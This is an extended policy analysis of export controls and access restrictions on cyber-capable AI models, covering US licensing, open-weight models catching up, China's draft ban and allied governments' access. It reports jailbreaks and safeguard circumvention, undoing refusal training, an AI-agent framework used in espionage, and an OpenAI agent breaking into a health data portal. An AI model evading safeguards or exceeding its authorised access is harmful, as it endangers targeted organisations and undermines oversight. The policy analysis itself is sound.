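The rule can still affect a model provider indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts computing power as "for" a Chinese company if a data centre's customer trains models for that company or supplies models to it. A French AI developer that rents chips in Malaysia and serves a large Chinese client could therefore create a licensing problem for the data centre. The licence would still cover the chips, and the 12,000,000 limit would still apply.

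### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the agency's powers to remote access through cloud services but has not passed. The law firm WilmerHale infers from this support that BIS thought it needed a new law, and doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the rule's text describes it as "a logical extension of existing controls".

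The government's argument is strongest for new shipments. Commerce has long restricted exports because of what a buyer will do with them, and a chip sent to Malaysia is plainly an export. The Act also provides support for regulating a later change of use, since its definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use.

The argument is weaker for a data centre that imported its chips lawfully and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, because it has not shipped anything new or changed how it uses the chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a data centre would break if it carried on without a licence.

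BIS says some of these arrangements were never lawful. It now reads a 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China as covering a remote customer that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Data centre operators had some notice of the risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military use. But BIS did not say then that renting most of a data centre's capacity to a customer headquartered in China was already a violation.

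Even if BIS wins this argument, its reasoning would not extend easily to hosted models. BIS can attach conditions to a chip because somebody exports the chip. When a model stays in the United States, nobody exports it, so BIS has no export of the model through which to restrict who uses it.

### Could a licence rule cover hosted models?

The EAR already forbid Americans to knowingly support military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries without a licence, and "support" includes services. An American developer that knowingly gave a Chinese military intelligence unit an account could break this rule even if it sent no software. This rule is a firmer legal basis than the theory that every foreign user receives an export, but it would not justify an order covering every country.

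For anything broader, Commerce could amend its definition of an export to include remote use of listed models. Under the Act, an export "includes" sending an item abroad, and the department's lawyers could argue that the word allows other kinds of transaction to count too. A court might well disagree, particularly since BIS gave the opposite advice for years and then asked Congress for more power. A new law would be safer, but sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act would have to reintroduce it in the Congress that meets in January and state whether it covers models as well as chips.

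The drafters would then have to define the controlled service. A list of model names would soon be out of date, and a rule based on weights could not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A better rule would control access to a listed capability when the relevant safeguards are off. A developer could then keep selling the filtered version without a licence if the filters met a published standard.

The rule would also have to specify whose access matters. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that compliance could extend to direct requests from customers' software, to AI agents and to internal tools that pass data to a controlled model. A foreign contractor might use the model without knowing it, because a company's help desk software sends it every question. A developer would need several kinds of check:

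- For an individual, a verified identity, citizenship or residence status, and usual location.
- For an organisation, its registration, headquarters, owners and intended use.
- For a company that builds the model into its own product, similar information about that company's customers.
- For automated agents, a record of which person or organisation each one is working for.
- For all of them, renewed checks when ownership, staff or use changes.

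Anthropic and OpenAI already perform many of these checks for their trusted access programmes. Licences could realistically go to a few hundred or even a few thousand organisations, each responsible for its own staff. The terms of 26 June worked roughly like this.

The same checks would be much harder to apply to a public product with hundreds of millions of users. A user can disguise their location or borrow an American's account. Asking about citizenship also creates legal risks for employers. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its export checks had discriminated against lawful immigrants. BIS usually takes weeks to decide on a licence, so a developer could not apply separately for each new user.

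BIS made its chip rule more manageable by ignoring small customers, but that would not work for cyber attacks. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips for months, so a high-volume customer is worth investigating. But in AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated network at a median cost of $168 in model use. Any spending limit low enough to catch an attacker on that budget would also catch many ordinary programmers.

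A workable rule would therefore apply to organisations that want a model with its cyber safeguards off, and leave the developer to monitor the filtered public version. It would still depend on honest applicants and good filters, because anyone who jailbroke the public version would avoid the licence system.

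## How long restriction can hold: rival developers, open-weight models and China

Once a developer publishes the weights of a model that hacks as well as Mythos, anyone with suitable computers can run it without a licence, an identity check or a filter. Restriction can therefore delay attackers but not stop them for good. The delay gives defenders a head start, which lasts from the day they first use a restricted model to the day attackers can freely run a comparable one.

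### What a head start is worth

Defenders gain only what they repair in that time. In the simplest case:

flaws repaired in time = repairs per week × weeks of head start

Maintainers have been patching the flaws from Anthropic's open-source scans at roughly 23 a week. At that rate, they would fix about 400 during a four-month head start and about 700 during a seven-month one. If they doubled their pace, they would fix about 800 in four months, more than they would now fix in seven. Defenders have some control over how fast they make repairs, but little over when a rival model appears.

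The formula makes the defenders' position look better than it is, because a patch protects nobody until operators install it, and an attacker's model may find flaws the defenders did not.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, testers gave each model 70 single-skill tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran it on simulated networks. They then looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

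| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek's model did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few test networks, and because it is unclear whether a model that stalls halfway lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

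AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but each estimate covers only a few models. The institute made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than it measured.

A more serious limit of AISI's estimate is that the two models GLM-5.2 most closely matches both came out before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Open models that usually trail by five months could take much longer to catch up after a jump.

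### The sum for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the gap of 4 to 7 months held, attackers would get a comparable open-weight model between 7 August and 7 November. With the older gap of 6 to 10 months, they would get it between 7 October and 7 February 2027.

The first serious candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. The British and American institutes tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs and completed 17 of its 32 steps on average. The April version of Mythos Preview had finished three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps.

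The difference between one success in ten and three in ten is too small to rank the models, but K3 did clearly worse than the leading models in a test of writing exploits. The institutes gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Those models may have included some newer than Mythos Preview, so the test is a better measure of K3's distance from the frontier in July than of its distance from Mythos.

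K3 completed slightly more steps on average than Opus 4.6, a model five months older, which fits AISI's estimate. K3 did not match Mythos, so the head start lasted at least sixteen weeks. The institutes last updated the K3 results on 12 August, so those results don't show whether the head start had ended by November. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but by November other Chinese developers were weakening or withholding their new models. AISI measured the gap before those developers changed course, so the calculation is less reliable now than it was in July.

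OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the same calculation gives a date between early January and early April 2027. This is consistent with Peter Haigh's estimate that comparable open models will appear during 2027, though he works closely with AISI and may have relied on its figures.

### Building, copying or stealing an equivalent

Rival developers can reach the same capability independently. GPT-5.5 did so within about three weeks of the Mythos announcement, and by August four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. These models ended Anthropic's lead over its competitors but not the defenders' head start, because the models' developers still ran the safeguards and could close accounts.

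Chinese developers have less computing power. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ at which China's draft export rules would apply. Yet Chinese developers trail by only a few months, which suggests that they either train very efficiently or draw heavily on other developers' models.

That help can come from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This avoids much of the trial and error that went into training the original model. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of trying to distil American frontier models on an industrial scale, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*.

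The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other work. K3 scored 32% on the exploit test, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. A distilled model learns only from the answers another model gives. If that model's filters block requests for exploits, the developer copying it will collect many examples of good programming and very few of attacks. Restricting a model's cyber functions would then slow imitators as well as attackers. This is a guess, because nobody outside Moonshot knows how the company trained K3. Imitators would also still gain some hacking ability, because general programming skill carries over to hacking to some extent.

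Theft of the weights would immediately end defenders' head start, at least over the thief. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in its report on the technology sector to groups linked to China. eWeek adds that the groups appeared to want intellectual property and AI capabilities, among other things. This is evidence of motive and opportunity, but neither account describes a theft of frontier weights. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so criminals might not benefit for some time, and defenders might not learn that their head start was over.

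### What attackers already do with weaker models

An attacker may not need a single model as good as Mythos. In one test, small open-weight models that were shown the relevant code recognised a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. The result led some people to doubt that Mythos was special, but the small models did not have to pick that code out of a whole program, which is the first step in finding a flaw.

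Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (short blocks of code) and one of them contains a serious flaw. A small model checking them one by one might recognise the flaw 90% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of the sound functions. It would produce about 500 false alarms and probably one true one. Someone would then have to check every alarm, and the most convincing check is to build a working exploit, which is the part K3 was worst at. Small models can still help an attacker who has a stronger model, or patient staff, to sort the results.

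Software that coordinates several AI agents can also make up for a weaker model. In October a China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used such a system, ARTEX, to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the attacks lasted 11 days and that ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. One agent divided up the work, others planned and carried it out, and a person gave instructions at the main decision points.

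The number of victims is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told CyberScoop that the group had broken into about 140, including cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, whereas a human intruder typically manages up to 40.

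In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the limit AISI sets for one run on its ranges. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 with V4-Pro and $1,190 with Opus. CrowdStrike's token count leaves out the other agents, and the group may have used a different DeepSeek version. Even so, the cost difference is large enough to explain why an attacker might accept a weaker model and let it try many more times.

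Google's threat researchers were less impressed. One of them, Rohit Nambiar, called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. He had not yet seen evidence of hacking without a human in charge. Help Net Security notes that the techniques were familiar. These points make the campaign less impressive as a feat of AI but more worrying for ordinary organisations, because people with modest skills used a model well behind the frontier to reach foreign ministries and telecommunications companies.

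ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. The withdrawal came too late to make much difference, as it would for published model weights.

Despite the campaign, restrictions on stronger models are having some effect if most attackers settle for a weaker one. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap and has weak safeguards, while the safeguards on Western models take much more effort to get around. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that some groups have used ChatGPT and Claude Code anyway.

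TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, and its researchers thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. K3 has more than two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Storing two trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take more. A wealthy state could afford those chips on the day the weights came out, but a small criminal group might have to wait for a cheaper version, so the head start ends at different times for different attackers.

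### China's request and its draft ban

Chinese open-weight models shorten the head start of American defenders. Chinese organisations have no access to the restricted American models, so Chinese defenders would have to rely on Chinese models for the same work. Anthropic reportedly refused a Chinese request for access to Mythos, though the Chinese embassy denied the account. A refusal would be consistent with Anthropic's existing ban on access from China.

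The Commerce Ministry proposed its own restrictions on 16 October. Its draft would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for another 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover AI-assisted network attacks, AI that writes and varies malicious code, and some AI agents for sensitive systems such as critical infrastructure and defence. AI that helps find software flaws has both defensive and offensive uses, so exporters would need a licence if it met certain technical conditions.

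The ministry's reasons are similar to those American officials gave in June. It worries that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could acquire the technology, as translated in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The bans were still a draft on 17 November, two days after the public consultation closed.

China's draft export rules might do little to delay powerful open-weight models. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that passed any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. But in answers reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, so a developer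 could in effect export as soon as it filed the paperwork. The rules would not cover technology that is already public.

A general model that can also write malicious code is harder to classify. Its developer could not export it at all if officials treated it as an attack technology, but could publish its weights with an automatic licence if they treated it as an ordinary large model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider what a technology actually does and what it is for, as well as its technical scores. This advice could support either classification.

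In the short term, the draft could even shorten the head start. ChinaTalk points out that it gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules apply. A developer could also keep a model just under two trillion parameters, though it might still need a licence under the other two thresholds.

### What Chinese companies have done

Some Chinese companies have gone further than the draft requires. The reporters Ding and Anderson write that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive skills and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users cannot download and adapt the full version.

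Alibaba's decision is the most restrictive, since the company can now monitor the model and withdraw it. It may also have had commercial reasons, since customers who cannot download a model have to pay for access to it. Weakening a model before publication is cheaper for users but easier to reverse. AISI warns that people who hold the weights can often undo training that teaches a model to refuse. Leaving attack material out of the training data should work better, because an attacker would then have to teach the model the missing skill. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, thinks this is a good balance between cost and effect but says no method removes the risk entirely.

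Before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. The warnings gave those organisations a small head start without permanently restricting the model.

None of this affects models people have already downloaded. The attackers who used DeepSeek in October can keep using it and improve the software around it.

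### If both countries restrict

A restriction by one country gives defenders a head start only until a developer elsewhere publishes a comparable model. Suppose a Chinese company would match an American model and publish the result after six months, and the next developer, in a third country, would do so after ten. If China also restricted its models, defenders would gain four more months. If the third country's developer needed only seven months, they would gain one more month.

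Voluntary restraint is fragile for the same reason. If five companies were each 80% likely to hold back a dangerous model, and decided independently, there would be only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five would do so. A binding rule would make their decisions less independent, but China's draft would not do this if it granted automatic licences for open-weight releases.

Export controls also do little to stop a state's own hackers from using powerful models. China's draft concerns transfers abroad, so a Chinese agency or its contractors could still use them at home. American intelligence agencies can likewise use models that foreigners cannot. If both governments restricted exports, it would probably lengthen the head start over criminals and smaller states but hardly change the one between the United States and China. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities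 as strategic assets. If so, it will want to keep them for itself, which may limit their spread without making its rivals safer.

The two countries have made some progress in talks on AI safety and on a way to notify each other of dangerous incidents, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. A notification system could help both countries respond to an attack, but it would not commit either to withholding a model.

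### Open weights and the American review

The US pre-release review reportedly exempts open-weight models, the kind that ends the head start gained by restricting access. Critics can fairly object that developers cannot withdraw these models once released. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests.

But an American review cannot hold back a Chinese model. Both of AISI's leading candidates in July were Chinese, so reviewing American open-weight models might not have delayed attackers at all. The exemption would matter much more if an American company were about to publish the first open-weight model to match Mythos.

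Restricting open-weight models would also deprive defenders of useful tools. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential code or patient records to another company. The provider cannot change the hospital's copy or switch it off, a protection Fable's customers did not have in June. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small organisation could therefore do about 45 times as many of those tasks for the same money.

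These benefits are a strong argument for the incremental-risk approach that Hoefer described, with each model compared against the best open-weight model already available to download. Restricting a model that is no better at hacking than that one would take it from law-abiding defenders, while attackers could still use the older model. The case against restriction is weaker for a model that would give attackers new capabilities, and a review could be limited to such models.

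A 30-day review of that kind would delay the developer by a month. If officials also let the makers of widely used software search their own code with the model, defenders would have that month to fix flaws before anyone could download the weights. The delay would achieve little if officials only studied the model.

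## What allied governments can do when the models are American

Defenders gain a head start only if they can use the restricted model while attackers cannot. Outside the United States, defenders' access depends on an American company and often on American officials.

An allied government may want to test a model to learn what an attacker with a similar one could do. It may also want to defend its own networks with the model, and to have assurance that nobody will withdraw it once hospitals and banks rely on it. Testing requires a few specialists and some weeks of access. Defence requires accounts for engineers in many organisations, and assurance requires a promise from someone with the power to keep it. Britain had early access for testing in April, but its banks could not use the same model for defence. No ally had assurance of continued access, because the June export order covered foreign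 nationals everywhere.

### British testers and British banks

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, AISI was the only organisation outside the United States to get access, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Eight days after the announcement, two British ministers warned companies in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI models were starting to do hacking work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026).

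In May, British banks still could not use Mythos to check their systems. According to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but access was "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration". This was weeks before the export order, so political delay could keep a model from an ally even without a known legal ban. The banks did have alternatives. In July Bailey wrote that many firms were already using the latest models they could get, and that GPT-5.5 had also shown a large improvement in cyber skill.

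AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June, but British users lost access to both three days after launch. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer complained that AISI had found ways around the safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. He wanted the institute to have legal power to delay or stop a release. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks. Early testing let Britain warn its companies but gave the government no control over the launch or the shutdown.

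### How AISI lost access and regained it

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

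On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

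This was reportedly a request, although some press accounts call it a ban. The June order, by contrast, carried the threat of criminal penalties. The Greek news site Enikos points out that a company that ignored the request risked displeasing the White House, which may have been enough to deter companies from sharing their models.

An unnamed American official gave two reasons: the White House wanted to secure US systems before the models went to partners, and the developers were American companies. The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early testing of Astra, unless American officials had finished their own review first.

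The request may explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. The company said only that the model was available to some US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including some abroad.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reports that Google had unveiled Argon less than two weeks earlier, limiting it to vetted security experts and giving the US government early access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, attributes the White House's change of mind to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan described several weeks of talks with American officials and developers, including at Dumfries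 House in Scotland and the UN General Assembly in New York (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

His announcement came 41 days after the release of Mythos 5.1 and 18 days after the Politico report. He did not name every model, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so the announcement does not establish that AISI received Mythos 5.1. AISI's December results do show that it had access to newer OpenAI models.

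AISI's access still depends on voluntary agreements. Narayan was confident about the latest models, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The next day, Conner asked whether the secret US review framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI would need an exception, which American officials could later withdraw.

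### Narayan's argument about democratic power

In the same speech, Narayan argued that control over foreign AI is "also a question of democratic power". Much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy, public services and security comes from abroad. He reasoned that if the British state cannot meaningfully control it, neither can the people it represents (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

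The June shutdown supports his argument. A British voter who depended on Fable could complain to a member of Parliament, but Parliament had no authority over the US Commerce Secretary. The argument gives less support to Narayan's own policy of early testing, through which ministers learn what a model can do but cannot decide who may use it. British ownership would not guarantee public control either, because ministers could run the model under rules that nobody outside government could read.

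Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, criticised the plans for containing no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She said even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply only to essential service operators that suffer an attack.

Narayan had promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which does not commit him to any particular law. The rules Polo wants would not secure access to the models. They could require OpenAI to report an incident that affected a British hospital, but Parliament could not make the United States allow OpenAI to serve that hospital.

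### The European Union's long wait

ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, was not among the first organisations with access to Mythos Preview. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered the agency access after a meeting in San Francisco. Info.sk reported that the terms had not been settled, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, ENISA was to join Glasswing and use the model only for defence.

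The June order complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after the US government eased its restrictions. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). The press had reported ENISA's admission to Glasswing in June, but this was only an offer, and ENISA waited another three months for working access.

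Accounts of the EU's wait for access start from different dates. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) refers to five months of negotiations. ENISA waited 156 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

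A five-month wait for access can use up most or all of the head start that a restricted model gives defenders. AISI's evidence suggests that open-weight models may trail by as little as four months, so attackers could have had something comparable to Mythos Preview by early August, about a month before ENISA got access. ENISA probably still gained something, because the first serious open-weight candidate had fallen short of Mythos and the agency received a newer model than the one announced in April.

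BDM reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Having a second supplier protects the agency if one developer refuses to serve it, but offers less protection against the US government, whose September request covered both companies.

The agency's account did not let banks test their own private code. European banks had no access to Mythos in the spring, and the French developer Mistral responded by starting work on its own model. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, nevertheless praised Anthropic for limiting access. A European official could reasonably want the model restricted and still want European banks to have access.

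#### What the AI Act allows

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand information and documents under Article 91 and can evaluate models, or have outside experts do so, under Article 92, as RUSI explains. The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether its developer has obeyed the Act or to investigate serious risks across the EU.

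These powers do not give anyone a right to use a model for defence. ENISA, for example, still needed Anthropic's agreement to search for flaws using Mythos.

The Act may not guarantee an evaluation of the newest restricted model, because it applies to models that developers place on the EU market. Anthropic could argue that the Act did not cover Mythos 5.1, which was offered only to American organisations. If Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission could reply that the same underlying model was already on the EU market. A court might have to decide, which would take much longer than the typical gap between model releases.

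RUSI adds that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A developer may be more willing to help ENISA, which wants to use the model for defence, than the AI Office, which may later find the developer in breach of the law.

### Japan, India, Canada and Australia

If Info.sk is right that AISI was the only foreign organisation with access at launch, no organisation in India, Japan, Canada or Australia had it. Governments and regulators in these countries began by talking to banks. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and officials on 23 April. The next day, Japan's Financial Services Agency hosted a meeting where participants agreed to form a working group. The Bank of Canada also called in major lenders, and Australia's banking regulator held several meetings. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

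Anthropic's expansion of Glasswing on 2 June reached more than 15 countries, but the published partner totals are not broken down by country, so it is unclear whether any of these four governments gained access. Ten days later, the export order stopped foreign partners from using Mythos 5.

Britain's AISI had already announced a deeper partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 May. The two institutes can share knowledge about testing, but neither can promise the other access to an American model.

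Australia also suffered harm from a model it did not control. Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and accessed files. Withholding models from allied agencies would not prevent such incidents, and it could leave those agencies less able to investigate them.

### Why Washington holds access close, and why allies object

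The American case for restricting access is partly about security. Each new partner increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse access, and American officials cannot supervise a company in Seoul as closely as one in Ohio. If a new model exposes flaws in American systems, the government also has an interest in fixing them before testers abroad see what the model can do.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave Congress another reason for the June block. According to MLex, he described it as part of an effort to create standards for judging whether the strongest models threaten national security, and he expected public rules to follow. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). So the Commerce Department apparently had no duty to consult the officials who handle relations with allies before cutting those allies off.

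Allies reply that countries share the systems they are trying to protect. Bailey (2026) accepted in July that some restriction was an important part of managing the risk. But banks around the world depend on the same suppliers, software and infrastructure, and he warned that differences between countries in cyber capability and ability to recover could have effects far from where an incident begins.

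Suppose an American bank uses Mythos to repair all its systems, but sends payments through a clearing house in London that has no access to the model. An attacker who disables the clearing house can stop the American bank's payments too. An American partner could find and report flaws in software that it and the clearing house both buy, which would protect the clearing house without giving it the model, but the partner could not find mistakes in the clearing house's private code or settings. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for organisations whose failure would spread across borders, and weaker for an ordinary company.

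Both arguments can support a short American head start. If attackers are four months behind, a 30-day US review still leaves allied defenders about three months, but a wait as long as ENISA's would leave them none.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost | Delay | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or alliance arrangement | Little money, but possible concessions elsewhere | Months or years | Testing, defence and notice of withdrawal, if the terms cover them and Washington keeps to them |
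| Contract with a developer | Usage fees and staff | Weeks or months; over three months for ENISA | Use of an agreed model until the company or the US government stops it |
| National model | Probably hundreds of millions of pounds or more | Probably years | Control over the model, but no guarantee of its quality |
| Open-weight model | Computers and staff | Quick to install, but months behind the frontier | A copy that its developer cannot withdraw |

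**An alliance arrangement** is the only option that could secure all three kinds of access to the strongest American models. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to have their institutes test models together, but that did not prevent the September request, which came from a different American office. The American institute has also been an unsteady partner. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in August that it had no permanent director and cited reports that the White House had removed two of its leaders.

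A stronger agreement would have to bind the White House and the Commerce Department. It could require them to give notice before withdrawing access, and automatically exempt named hospitals, banks and utilities in allied countries from emergency orders. The Commerce Department's June list of exempt American organisations shows that such exemptions are practical. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so a narrow agreement on access looks more achievable than the global principles that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants.

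Allies can also work with each other. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June, and Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, argued for closer work with other "middle power" nations alongside the American relationship, according to RUSI. Such partnerships can pool expertise and bargaining power, but they do not give allies a model as strong as Mythos. The British government also hopes to gain influence by making technology that others need, partly through its £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, but this will help only if American developers come to depend on British products.

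**A contract** is quicker, but no contract allows a developer to ignore an export order. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services. But a lawsuit might well last longer than the nineteen-day shutdown in June. An allied government could ask for more practical protection, such as help moving its work to another supplier's model.

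**A national model** appeals to people who think Britain is too dependent on American suppliers. They include Harriet Rees, a government AI champion, whose warning appears in CeFPro's *Britain Warned Against Overseas AI Dependence* (2026). Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train such a model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

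The computing cost of a single training run makes this more plausible than it sounds. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. That comes to £140 million at an assumed rental price of £2 an hour. The largest Chinese runs, at about a fifth of that size, would cost roughly £28 million.

But these sums leave out failed experiments, data, salaries and the cost of running the finished model. Chinese developers may also have saved money by learning from the answers of American models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that British industrial electricity costs three times as much as American, which would raise the cost. The government has committed £1.6 billion to sovereign AI, but splits it between the hardware plan and a £500 million fund for British AI companies.

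A group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", RUSI reports. If the developers trained it on American chips, the United States could not switch off the finished model but could still restrict access to the hardware needed to train its successor. Mistral's project would face the same problem.

**Open-weight models** are available now, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Tarassenko warned against relying on Chinese open models, and a government that runs one on its own computers still cannot be sure its advice is sound. Future versions may also not be open, since Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights.

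A health ministry could still use an open-weight model for routine code scanning and buy access to an American model for harder work, such as testing a whole network. British officials found little difference between many of the best models at routine code scanning. The ministry's staff should practise switching between the two models. If they turned off the American model for a week, they would learn which work stopped and how much of it the open-weight model could do.

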